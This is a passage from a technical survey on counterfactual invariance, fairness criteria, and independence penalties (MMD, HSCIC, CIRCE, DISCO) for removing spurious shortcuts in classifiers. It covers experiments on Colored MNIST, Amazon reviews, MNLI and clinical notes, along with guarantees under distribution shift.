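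Kavak and colleagues respond to the gap by aiming for a weaker property, causal stability, which concerns the distribution of predictions for groups of examples. One part of the definition requires that if every example's label were set to 1, the predictor's outputs would have the same distribution for examples whose label really was 1 as for those whose label was 0. Another part requires that the outputs not depend on attributes through which the label acts on the input, such as colour in Colored MNIST. Kavak and colleagues prove that under their anti-causal graph, independence given the label is sufficient for causal stability if no unobserved common causes remain. The coin predictor is causally stable, so causal stability does not guarantee that a prediction stays the same when a single digit is repainted. Kavak and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that every value of the attribute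 occurs with every label. If all waterbirds in a dataset of photographs appeared on water, there would be no waterbirds on land to compare them with.

### Counterfactual fairness and group fairness

Fairness researchers faced a version of this problem before the term counterfactual invariance existed. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. This is counterfactual invariance with group membership as Z.

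"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it overcharges that race, even though race is not an input to the model. In a linear model, a regression on colour and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair. Omitting race to keep predictions from depending on it can therefore cause that dependence.

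In this literature, the marginal condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, is called demographic parity. A lender satisfies it by approving equal shares of each group. The conditional one, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, is called equalised odds. It requires the lender to approve equal shares of each group among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. The theorem from Veitch and colleagues thus implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity in the causal direction with confounding, and equalised odds in the other two rows of their table.

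Anthis and Veitch extend this to a third group criterion, calibration, written $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$. It requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group. They match each criterion with a source of bias:

| Source of bias | Example | Criterion | Measured gap in parity / odds / calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity | −0.0005 / 0.0906 / −0.8158 |
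| Selection on the label | Illness and social status both affect who gets a lab test | Equalised odds | 0.1321 / −0.0021 / 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | Finances and group membership both affect who uses a certain bank | Calibration | 0.1428 / 0.0789 / 0.0040 |

The last column comes from an experiment in which Anthis and Veitch took a dataset of adult incomes and added a simulated protected group and each kind of bias in turn. They trained an ordinary model on the inputs and group membership, then averaged its two predictions for each person, one for each group. This average is counterfactually fair if the association is purely spurious. For each kind of bias, the matching gap is close to zero and the others are much larger. The experiment confirms that a fair predictor meets the matching criterion, but it does not test the converse.

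Anthis and Veitch conclude that, in each context, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching criterion. They assume faithfulness, which means that the only independences in the data are those that the graph implies. The coin predictor seems to be a counterexample, but it violates this assumption because colour affects its output and yet is independent of it. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have measure zero, is weak for a predictor trained to satisfy an independence condition, because training then searches for such cancellations. Silva similarly compares enforcing demographic parity to creating an unfaithful distribution.

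The calibration row also fails for some counterfactually fair predictors. In that graph, Y is independent of Z given $X_Z^\perp$, and the proof replaces $X_Z^\perp$ with f(X). This step is valid only if f(X) keeps all the information in $X_Z^\perp$ about Y. For example, a constant predictor is counterfactually fair, but it is calibrated only if both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes, and selection generally makes those rates differ.

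Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, made the stronger claim that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejects their proof because it constructs a hidden variable from the predictor's output and then treats that variable as a real cause of the person's features. The length score illustrates the problem, because it satisfies parity for every value of ρ. Silva accepts that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, for example if the attribute shifts everyone's features by the same amount and the predictor is linear.

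Failing a test is more informative than passing it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in its model of the Berkeley admissions, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if there is no confounding. The gap between men's and women's overall admission rates is therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness, even though the gap disappears within departments. Kusner and colleagues' definition counts every effect of sex on admission, including any effect through the choice of department. Someone who considers that effect legitimate needs a definition that excludes it, for which overall parity is not the right test.

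### How an analyst could know which graph holds

The analyst has to know whether the text causes the label and, if it does, whether confounding or selection links the label to the attribute. Anthis and Veitch point to methods that infer parts of a graph from data, but their own results are meant for people already willing to commit to a causal structure. Data alone often do not determine the direction of the arrows. The most direct evidence is the order in which the data were produced. For example, helpfulness votes come after the review, while MNLI labels came before the sentences.

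Even a clear account of data collection can fit more than one graph. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe models that detect mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, with the site as the attribute. One site deliberately collects notes rich in such mentions for training and later switches to ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues draw the site as a common cause of the notes and the label, and they use the conditional test for both causal directions, text to label and label to text. In the anti-causal direction, where the label causes the text, the path analysis also gives the conditional test. But if annotators assign the label by reading the note, the text causes the label, and the path analysis with the site as a common cause gives the marginal test. One could also describe the deliberate collection as selection on site and label, which again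 gives the conditional test if the association is purely spurious.

An analyst can partly check which signature is correct if they know of a feature that helps predict the label and that the attribute cannot affect. For product reviews, this could be a price that the shop set before anyone wrote a review. A predictor based on price alone is counterfactually invariant to sentiment, so it must satisfy the correct signature. The marginal test is correct if price is independent of sentiment overall but not among reviews with the same label, and the conditional test is correct if the pattern is reversed. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is such a feature, and it supports the conditional test. If price depends on sentiment both overall and within labels, perhaps because expensive products please people more, neither test is valid as it stands, and the analyst has to find and record the common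 cause.

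## Training with an independence penalty

An analyst can use the signature to reject a finished predictor, but also to train a better one. Veitch and colleagues add a term to the ordinary loss that is zero when the predictions satisfy the signature and grows as they depart from it:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}(f)$$

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label. The analyst chooses λ, which sets how much training accuracy to give up for independence. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to ERM. Only the penalty uses the attribute Z, so the trained predictor needs just the input X.

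### Measuring dependence with a kernel

If Z is binary, $f(X) \perp Z$ means that the predictions have the same distribution for Z = 0 as for Z = 1. Any distance between distributions that we can estimate from samples could therefore serve as the penalty. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define as the largest gap between the averages of any one function ω under the two distributions:

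$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\omega\in\Omega}\big(E_P[\omega]-E_Q[\omega]\big)$$

If the class Ω held only straight lines, the MMD would compare the two means and nothing else. Researchers usually choose a richer class through a kernel, a function k(t, t′) that scores how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-(t-t')^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth σ sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. With this kernel the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical, and nobody has to search for the best ω, because

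$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=E[k(T,T')]+E[k(U,U')]-2E[k(T,U)],$$

where T and T′ are independent draws from P, and U and U′ from Q. The MMD is large when outputs resemble others from their own group more than they resemble those from the other group.

The marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes that comparison separately for each label and adds the results:

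$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\ P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\big)$$

For a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1, the MMD is proportional to the difference between the two groups' shares of 1s. With σ = 1 the factor is about 0.89, which gives these values for the pooled Colored MNIST data:

| Predictor | Error | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 15% | 0.89 | 1.77 |
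| Shape rule | 25% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Always the same label | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we use the error rate as the loss and choose among these three predictors. With the conditional penalty, the shape rule has the lowest total for every λ above 0.06. With the marginal penalty, which doesn't match the graph, the shape rule has the lowest total only for λ between about 0.17 and 0.81, and above that the constant predictor does. So the wrong penalty can still lead us to the right predictor, but only if λ is in that range.

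Even the right penalty can fail in practice when λ is too large. Networks train on small random batches, and Veitch and colleagues compute the penalty on each batch. The simplest estimate replaces the expectations with averages over all pairs in the batch, including each output paired with itself. Those self-pairs make the estimate positive even when the two distributions are equal. A batch of 64 Colored MNIST images contains about 27 red and 5 green digits with label 1, and for these the shape rule's estimated MMD is typically around 0.2 instead of 0. In a batch of 1,024, the size that Veitch and colleagues used, it is around 0.05. A constant predictor has a penalty of exactly zero in every batch, so training favours it when λ is large enough. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias but not the noise. In an experiment with sentence pairs, Veitch and colleagues found that an over-regularised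 model gave every input the same label.

A penalty that takes less compute, such as the covariance between predictions and the attribute, can miss dependence entirely. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with single-cell data from two tissues, altered so that the tissue changes the variance of some variables but not their mean. The covariance was therefore zero, and a covariance penalty failed at every strength. Adding a kernel penalty fixed this at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 5 the combined penalty failed even on data where the covariance penalty alone had been sufficient.

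### Stress tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties in 2021 on BERT, an early Google language model, which they trained further on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they assigned each review an attribute Z by coin toss and marked it by adding a meaningless suffix to "the" and one other common word, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" for one outcome. The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They resampled the reviews until the label and Z agreed in only 30% of them, which left 13,315 for training. A rule that read only the suffix would have been right 70% of the time by predicting the opposite label. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual.

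The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty matches the causal graph. At that penalty's best setting, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in 1.4% of test reviews, and accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly fell. With the marginal penalty, the swap changed the label in at least 2.8% of reviews, and accuracy fell greatly. A low rate of changed labels is little evidence of invariance when accuracy has collapsed, because a model that gives almost every review the same label rarely changes its prediction.

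In the second experiment, Z was an attribute already in the reviews, the star rating (one or two against four or five), used as a proxy for sentiment. For the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", and Veitch and colleagues created its correlation with Z by selecting reviews. For the causal task, the label was whether a review had enough "helpful" votes, with a threshold that depended on the rating. This threshold replaces a real confounder. It ties the label directly to the sentiment, but the graph still implies the marginal signature. In both tasks the label and Z agreed 30% of the time. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

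In both tasks, the matching penalty made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swaps. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule outputs 1 more often for red digits than for green ones, so a predictor that still uses shape can equalise the two rates only by also using colour. The marginal penalty can therefore train a network to use the attribute, which may explain the increased sensitivity.

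These tests give the penalty support that the theory cannot, because Fawkes and Evans proved that no independence condition limits how much a prediction can change. But the evidence is narrow, since the suffix is unusually easy to separate from the rest of the text and the adjective swaps change only part of a review's sentiment.

### Weighting the examples

Makar and colleagues combine an MMD penalty with weights on the training examples. In their graph, the label and the attribute both cause the input and are correlated, but neither causes the other. They give each example the weight

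$$u(y,z)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,Z=z)},$$

which makes label and attribute independent in the weighted data. The same weights work for Colored MNIST. Red digits with label 1 make up 42.5% of the pooled data but would make up 25% under independence, so each gets a weight of 0.59. Green digits with label 1 make up 7.5% and get a weight of 3.33. In the weighted data, the colour rule is right half the time and the shape rule still 75% of the time. The shape rule now passes the marginal test as well as the conditional one, because red and green digits have the same mix of labels.

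With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, since the best predictor in the weighted data ignores the attribute. With limited data, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the loss. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, weighting the Colored MNIST data cuts the effective sample size by about half. The penalty partly makes up for this. For linear models, Makar and colleagues show that it limits how much the model can rely on the direction in which the attribute shifts the average input. This narrows the set of functions that training can select without excluding the right one. They also report that the penalty helps with small samples even when the data contain no shortcut. When there is a shortcut, the weights are still necessary, because the marginal penalty that Makar and colleagues use gives biased results on the unweighted data.

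Their penalty applies to the network's internal representation, while Kavak and colleagues apply theirs only to the final prediction. A network trained with Kavak and colleagues' penalty can still use the attribute to interpret the input, for example by accounting for the lighting in a photograph, as long as its output does not depend on the attribute.

### Continuous and multiple attributes

Makar and colleagues consider only a binary label and a binary attribute. The MMD penalty extends to more categories, but it always compares groups. If the attribute is continuous, such as age, the analyst has to sort examples into bins because almost no two share a value. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. Ten binary attributes and a binary label have 2,048 combinations, twice the number of examples in a batch of 1,024.

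Quinzan and colleagues avoid groups by asking how far the joint distribution of prediction and attribute is from what it would be if the two were independent. A kernel turns each distribution into a point μ in a space of functions, and the distance between two such points is an MMD. For each value s of the conditioning variables S, their measure is

$$\text{HSCIC}(s)=\big\|\mu_{f(X),Z\mid s}-\mu_{f(X)\mid s}\otimes\mu_{Z\mid s}\big\|,$$

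where the second term stands for the joint distribution under independence. The name abbreviates Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero for almost every s exactly when prediction and attribute are independent given S. It works for any mix of continuous and categorical variables. If S is continuous, no two examples have the same s, so Quinzan and colleagues estimate each μ by kernel ridge regression, which borrows information from examples with similar values.

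They also prove a condition that is sufficient for counterfactual invariance in their distributional sense. It requires a known causal graph, noise terms that can be recovered from each variable and its causes, and more independence. In their simulations, the attribute affects a variable L, which affects the label, and S is a confounder. The predictions must be independent of both Z and L given S. A predictor that uses only L and S can satisfy this exactly only if it ignores L. The penalty is therefore no better, when fully enforced, than dropping every input that the attribute affects, which Kusner and colleagues had already proposed. The penalty is useful at intermediate strengths, where the predictor keeps some of the information in L. In the simulations, it then had a lower error than dropping the inputs, with almost the same invariance.

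Because Quinzan and colleagues generated these data, they could also compute each prediction under many values of the attribute and measure its variance. Both the variance and the HSCIC fell as the penalty's weight increased, even for attributes with 50 dimensions. They repeated the test on Adult, a real income dataset, with gender and age as the attributes. Accuracy dropped at first and then stayed level as the predictions became more invariant. However, the counterfactuals for Adult came from a fitted model, and nobody can check whether that model is correct.

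Quinzan and colleagues name the amount of computation HSCIC needs as a limitation. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces a related penalty, CIRCE, that needs less computation. HSCIC requires three times as many regressions as CIRCE and has to repeat two of them in every batch. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) instead subtracts from each variable the value that a kernel regression predicts, then measures the dependence between the residuals. However, subtracting a predicted mean does not remove every influence of the conditioning variable. If the prediction and the attribute both vary more at high values of the label, their residuals are dependent even when the prediction and the attribute are independent given the label.

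Adversarial training replaces the kernel with a second network, which learns to predict the attribute from the main network's activations while the main network learns to prevent this. It can handle continuous attributes, and each additional attribute needs its own predictor. In the version Kavak and colleagues describe, the predictors receive only the activations, not the label, so they push the network towards marginal independence, which is the wrong condition for anti-causal data.

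### Conditional distance correlation

Kavak and colleagues use distances instead of kernels to compare predictions and attributes. Their penalty, DISCO, rests on the idea that if two variables are dependent, the distances between examples on one variable are related to the distances on the other. For each example i in a batch, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give every example a weight according to how close its label is to that of example i.
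2. Compute the distances between all pairs of predictions, and those between all pairs of attribute values.
3. Centre both tables of distances by subtracting the weighted row and column averages and adding back the overall average.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, take the weighted sum, and divide by the corresponding measure of each table's own variation.

The average over all i estimates the squared conditional distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only under conditional independence. Calculating it directly for a batch of 1,024 examples requires tables with 1,024³ entries, which take up more than 4 gigabytes each. One variant, DISCO_m, uses only a fifth of the examples as reference points. Another, sDISCO, rearranges the algebra to get the exact result from tables with 1,024² entries.

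The weights in the first step depend on a bandwidth, and the penalty can fail if that bandwidth is too wide or too narrow. A very wide bandwidth weights every example equally whatever its label, which turns the conditional penalty into a marginal one. A very narrow bandwidth compares each example only with itself, so the penalty vanishes.

Kavak and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, all of which they treat as anti-causal:

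- dSprites and Blob are artificial images with a continuous label. The attribute is a shape's horizontal position in dSprites and the brightness of a second spot in Blob.
- YaleB asks for the pose of a face and has two continuous attributes, which give the direction of the light.
- FairFace asks for a person's labelled sex, with skin tone as the attribute.
- Waterbirds asks for the type of bird, with the background as the attribute.
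- MNLI asks how two sentences are related, with the presence of a negation word as the attribute.

The first two columns of results give R², the share of variation explained. The next three give balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, and the last gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
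| No penalty | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.356 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.716 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
| DISCO_m | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |
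| No penalty, unbiased training data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

A DISCO variant is the best penalty on every dataset except Waterbirds, where CIRCE is ahead. It beats the best non-DISCO penalty by 0.096 on YaleB and 0.082 on dSprites, but by only 0.044 on MNLI, 0.014 on FairFace and 0.011 on Blob. Where label and attribute are both categorical, group DRO does about as well. This simpler method minimises the loss of the worst label-attribute group and has no independence penalty. It scored 0.840 on FairFace, 0.865 on Waterbirds and 0.755 on MNLI. On YaleB, even DISCO_m recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the bias.

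The datasets favour penalties of this kind because Kavak and colleagues built strong correlations into all of them except MNLI and added label noise to encourage models to use the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. The scores also depend on small details of the code. Correcting an error in an earlier implementation of sDISCO raised the YaleB score from 0.694 to 0.770 and lowered the Blob score from 0.788 to 0.751. In a speed test with batches of 1,024 images, CIRCE, HSCIC and sDISCO each took 28 to 30 seconds per pass through the data, even though HSCIC needs more regressions.

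A program draws the dSprites images, so Kavak and colleagues could move a shape sideways and measure how much the prediction changed. The average change was 0.058 for sDISCO, 0.064 for both HSCIC and CIRCE, and 0.084 for the adversarial method, for a label with a standard deviation of 0.2. The methods differed more in how well their predictions followed changes in the label, with an R² of 0.72 for sDISCO and about 0.60 for HSCIC and CIRCE. HSCIC and CIRCE had removed almost as much of the unwanted dependence as sDISCO, but also more of the useful signal.

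In another dSprites test, the task was to judge a shape's size, and both its horizontal and vertical positions were correlated with the label. Penalising only the horizontal position reduced the model's sensitivity to both positions, but some noticeable sensitivity remained. Penalising both nearly eliminated it.

### Choosing λ

An analyst can't choose λ by minimizing the training loss, because a larger λ usually makes predictions on familiar data worse. Quinzan and colleagues suggest training a predictor without a penalty, setting a tolerance, such as a 5% drop in accuracy, and then searching between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ for the largest λ that stays within it. On Colored MNIST, a tolerance of five points would exclude the invariant predictor, because the best predictor on the pooled data is right 85% of the time and the invariant one, which uses shape, only 75%. To set the tolerance well, the analyst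 has to know how much accuracy the shortcut contributes.

Makar and colleagues first discard every model whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. They use held-out data because a network can overfit the penalty as well as the loss, which would make the MMD on the training examples an underestimate. However, a significance test on a small sample often misses a real dependence, so more models pass when an analyst has less data.

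Kavak and colleagues choose λ and the bandwidth by performance on a validation set in which label and attribute are uncorrelated. This measures the performance the analyst cares about, but it requires data without the bias. For MNLI they could not build such a set without discarding too many examples, so they used worst-group accuracy instead. They also searched each method's own settings, trying 36 combinations for DISCO, 48 for conditional MMD, 108 for HSCIC and 125 for CIRCE.

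*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) removes the shortcut when the model is used, so there is no penalty to tune. It adopts the causal graph of Makar and colleagues and uses a language model to rewrite each text with the attribute set to a chosen value. For instance, it changes the names and pronouns in a biography before a classifier predicts the person's occupation. The method depends on edits that change only the attribute, and these are hard to get. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos too.

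## What counterfactual invariance guarantees under distribution shift

Stress tests measure how a predictor responds to edits to its input, but its users usually care more about its accuracy on data from elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues connect the two by proving that the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data is also the best counterfactually invariant predictor on new data, if the new data differ from the training data only in certain ways.

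### Causally compatible distributions

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they follow the same causal graph, have the same label frequencies, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder U or in the rule S that selects examples. If U is discrete, each distribution e has the form

$$P^e(x,y,z)=\sum_u p^e(u)\,P(x,y,z\mid u,\,S^e=1),$$

where only the confounder's frequencies $p^e(u)$ and the selection rule $S^e$ depend on e.

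For example, a shop that sold mostly clothing when it collected its training reviews may later sell mostly books. The Colored MNIST environments also fit the definition, because colouring digits at random and then discarding some by label and colour can produce any value of p.

The label frequencies have to stay fixed because they affect which predictor is best. Suppose 90% of the digits in a new dataset have label 1, and shape still matches the label 75% of the time. Always guessing 1 is then right 90% of the time, while the shape rule is right only 75% of the time, so the best invariant predictor now always guesses 1.

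The definition also excludes any change in how people express an opinion. If a site redesigns its review form and customers start describing the same shoes in different words, the result does not apply. Arjovsky and colleagues allow many more kinds of shift, under which only the causes of the label are safe to use. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) points out that allowing fewer shifts leaves more predictors invariant, including some that use effects of the label.

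### Why the best invariant predictor stays the best

An invariant predictor is a function of $X_Z^\perp$, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. If the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the best such function is the average label given $X_Z^\perp$. The proof therefore has to show that this average is the same in both distributions.

In the anti-causal direction, this follows from Bayes' rule:

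$$P(Y\mid X_Z^\perp)\propto P(X_Z^\perp\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Given the label, $X_Z^\perp$ is independent of the confounder and of selection, so changing either does not affect the first factor. The second factor is constant by definition. In Colored MNIST, for example, a high digit has label 1 with probability 75% whatever the value of p. The same argument works in the causal direction if there is selection but no confounding and the association is purely spurious.

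The guarantee requires a further assumption when there is confounding in the causal direction. Suppose half of all reviews discuss price. Clothing shoppers find exactly those reviews helpful, and book shoppers find exactly the others helpful. If 90% of the training reviews are about clothing, 90% of the reviews that discuss price are helpful. If only 10% of later reviews are about clothing, that figure falls to 10%. Half of all reviews are helpful in both datasets, so the two are causally compatible, but the best invariant predictor reverses between them.

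Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the association is purely spurious and that the confounder's effect is additive:

$$Y \leftarrow g(X_Z^\perp)+\tilde g(U)+\xi,\qquad E[\xi\mid X_Z^\perp]=0$$

The confounder then shifts the average label by the same amount for every topic. A change in the confounder's distribution could still move the overall average, but the fixed label frequencies prevent this. Additivity is a strong assumption for a yes-or-no label. If topic and product type each multiply the odds of a helpful vote, their effects on the probability of that vote are not additive.

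For anti-causal data, a predictor can keep its accuracy under compatible shifts without being counterfactually invariant. These shifts change how often each combination of label and attribute occurs, but not the distribution of inputs within each combination. If predictions are independent of the attribute given the label, the predictor's error rate for a given label is the same at every attribute value, so changing the mix does not affect its accuracy. The coin predictor, whose output flips whenever someone repaints a digit, is right half the time at every value of p. Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for shifts between data sources, also using only this conditional independence.

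The gap that Fawkes and Evans found between the signature and counterfactual invariance therefore matters for stress tests, but not for accuracy under these shifts. The claim about accuracy requires every combination to occur in the training data, because the signature does not cover missing ones. The claim also does not extend to the marginal signature in the confounded causal case, where a change in the confounder can alter the inputs within a combination.

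### When the invariant predictor is best in the worst case

The best invariant predictor may still be worse than one that uses the attribute. Veitch and colleagues compare predictors by their loss under the least favourable compatible distribution. They prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest such loss if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap, meaning that every attribute value that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

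For a predictor that benefits from using the attribute, the proof constructs a distribution where using it hurts performance. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is correct on red digits with label 1 and green digits with label 0. Overlap ensures that there are also red digits with label 0 and green digits with label 1. A sample of only those digits is causally compatible with the training data, and the colour rule gets them all wrong, while the shape rule still gets 75% right. If no red digit had label 0, no selection rule could produce such a sample.

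The shape rule protects against the worst case but is less accurate than the colour rule when the actual shift is mild. The colour rule is right with probability 1 − p, so the shape rule beats it only if p is above 0.25. A user who is confident that p will stay near its training values should prefer the colour rule.

The result fails if the association is not purely spurious. Suppose reviewers write "terrifying" only about horror films they liked. The word then indicates a good rating in any mix of genres, but an invariant predictor cannot use it because genre affects whether it appears. Veitch and colleagues use the same structure as a counterexample, with the input equal to 1 only when label and attribute are both 1. If this is the only input, the invariant predictor is a constant. Consider instead a predictor that is certain of label 1 when the input is 1 and otherwise outputs the overall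 frequency of label 1. It performs better than the constant if the input is ever 1, and never performs worse.

This example does not settle which predictor does better in the worst case, because the two tie in a sample that never contains the word. A second example from Veitch and colleagues settles the question. In it, the attribute completely determines the label through the input, so a predictor that uses the attribute makes no mistakes in any compatible distribution, while the invariant predictor is still a constant.

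### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions in 2021 on the Amazon reviews they had used for stress tests. The training sets for the helpfulness and product-category tasks contained 58,393 and 157,616 reviews, and label and sentiment agreed in 30% of the reviews. The test sets had other rates of agreement but kept the labels balanced. A model that guessed the opposite of the sentiment would be right 70% of the time in training and 20% on a test set with 80% agreement.

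Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy steeply as agreement rose, and the helpfulness model did worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the penalty that matched the causal graph were more accurate on the shifted test sets and somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. However, the helpfulness result is not a clean test of the theorem. The experimenters varied agreement by moving the vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so the same review could have different labels in different test sets.

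In the MNLI sentence pairs, contradictions often contain a negation word, so the experiment measured worst-group accuracy across the six combinations of label and negation. If a shift changes only the mix of these combinations, overall accuracy cannot fall below that of the worst group. The conditional MMD penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. These results agree with the theory, since annotators wrote the sentences to fit a label. The size of the gain is less certain, because conditional MMD barely improved on ordinary training in a later comparison by Kavak and colleagues.

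### Shifts between data sources

Clinical notes often contain clues to their source, such as a local acronym. If one hospital has more positive cases in the training data, a model can learn to predict the label from those clues. Tan and colleagues use the term provenance shift for a change in how common each label is within each source. Their 2026 toolkit, DeconDTN, creates such shifts by resampling real datasets while keeping the overall frequencies of labels and sources fixed.

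In their training data, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% of those from the other had label 1. The main test reversed these proportions, so a rule that read only the source would fall from 80% accuracy to 20%. They trained BERT with 18 methods on three tasks:

- detecting drug abuse in notes from two institutions
- predicting death in hospital, with the route of admission as the source
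- detecting hate speech in synthetic text and posts from a white supremacist forum

The table shows selected results, averaged over five runs. Each figure is the accuracy on whichever source the model handled worse.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
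| Discarding examples from common combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training, conditional on the label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The simplest remedy, repeating or discarding examples until label and source were independent, beat all the penalties on average. Tan and colleagues found similar results with sex, race and text genre in place of the source. The differences between ERM and the penalties were mostly within the variation between runs.

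However, Tan and colleagues use the conditional test only in their theory. The toolkit's MMD penalty compares the two sources without conditioning on the label. The adversarial method in the table does condition on the label, and it did no better than ERM. The datasets were also small, with 1,697 to 6,996 examples each.

A model's accuracy on data like the training set poorly predicted its accuracy after the shift. ERM still performed poorly even when the shifted data was used to choose when to stop training. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model's accuracy on one source is the average of its accuracies on the two labels, weighted by how common each label is there. A developer who measures accuracy for each combination of label and source can therefore estimate the effect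 of a compatible shift in advance.

### Matching a causal effect instead of removing it

The word "terrifying" illustrates a general objection to counterfactual invariance, which is that it discards information that would help in every environment. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose a softer requirement. When the attribute changes, the prediction should change by as much as the label does on average. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates the average causal effect $TE_a$ of each attribute a on the label, then minimises

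$$E[\ell(f(X),Y)]+R\sum_a E\Big[\big(f(X(a))-f(X(a'))-TE_a\big)^2\Big]$$

Here X(a) and X(a′) are two versions of the same input, and R is the strength of the penalty. If enthusiasm makes a review 10 percentage points more likely to be helpful, the predicted probability should also rise by 10 points. For an attribute with no effect, the penalty enforces ordinary counterfactual invariance.

This would let the shop in the helpfulness example keep some of the benefit of the detail that enthusiasm produces. It would not help with "terrifying", because in the anti-causal graph a film's genre has no causal effect on its rating, so the correct target is zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee for anti-causal data. Unlike the independence penalties, their penalty also requires pairs of counterfactual inputs. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3 produce these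 by rewriting the text.

An attribute's effect on the label is hardest to estimate when the spurious correlation is strongest. In one experiment with images of the digits 3 and 4, rotation had no effect on the label. One of the two estimators gave an effect of −0.01 when rotation was uncorrelated with the features that determined the label, but 0.31 when the two agreed in 99% of images. Training a classifier to match the 0.31 estimate teaches it to respond to rotation.

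Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimates only need to rank the attributes correctly, up to a constant factor. But the proof assumes a linear classifier with separate features for each attribute and a simpler penalty that shrinks each feature's weight in inverse proportion to its estimated effect. In their experiments on digits and tweets, AutoACER's predictions still changed less than those of the other methods when the spurious attribute changed, and its accuracy was similar to ERM's.

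### Adding unstable features back

Some features help predict the label in every environment, but their relationship to the label changes. In the Colored MNIST test environment, 90% of red digits have label 0, so reversing the colour rule gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape. A predictor can exploit this only if it gets some information about the new environment.

Jiang and Veitch do this with a few labelled examples. Their method, ACTIR, learns an invariant part g and an unstable part h of the predictor, and combines them in each environment e as

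$$f^e(X)=g(X)+M^e h(X),$$

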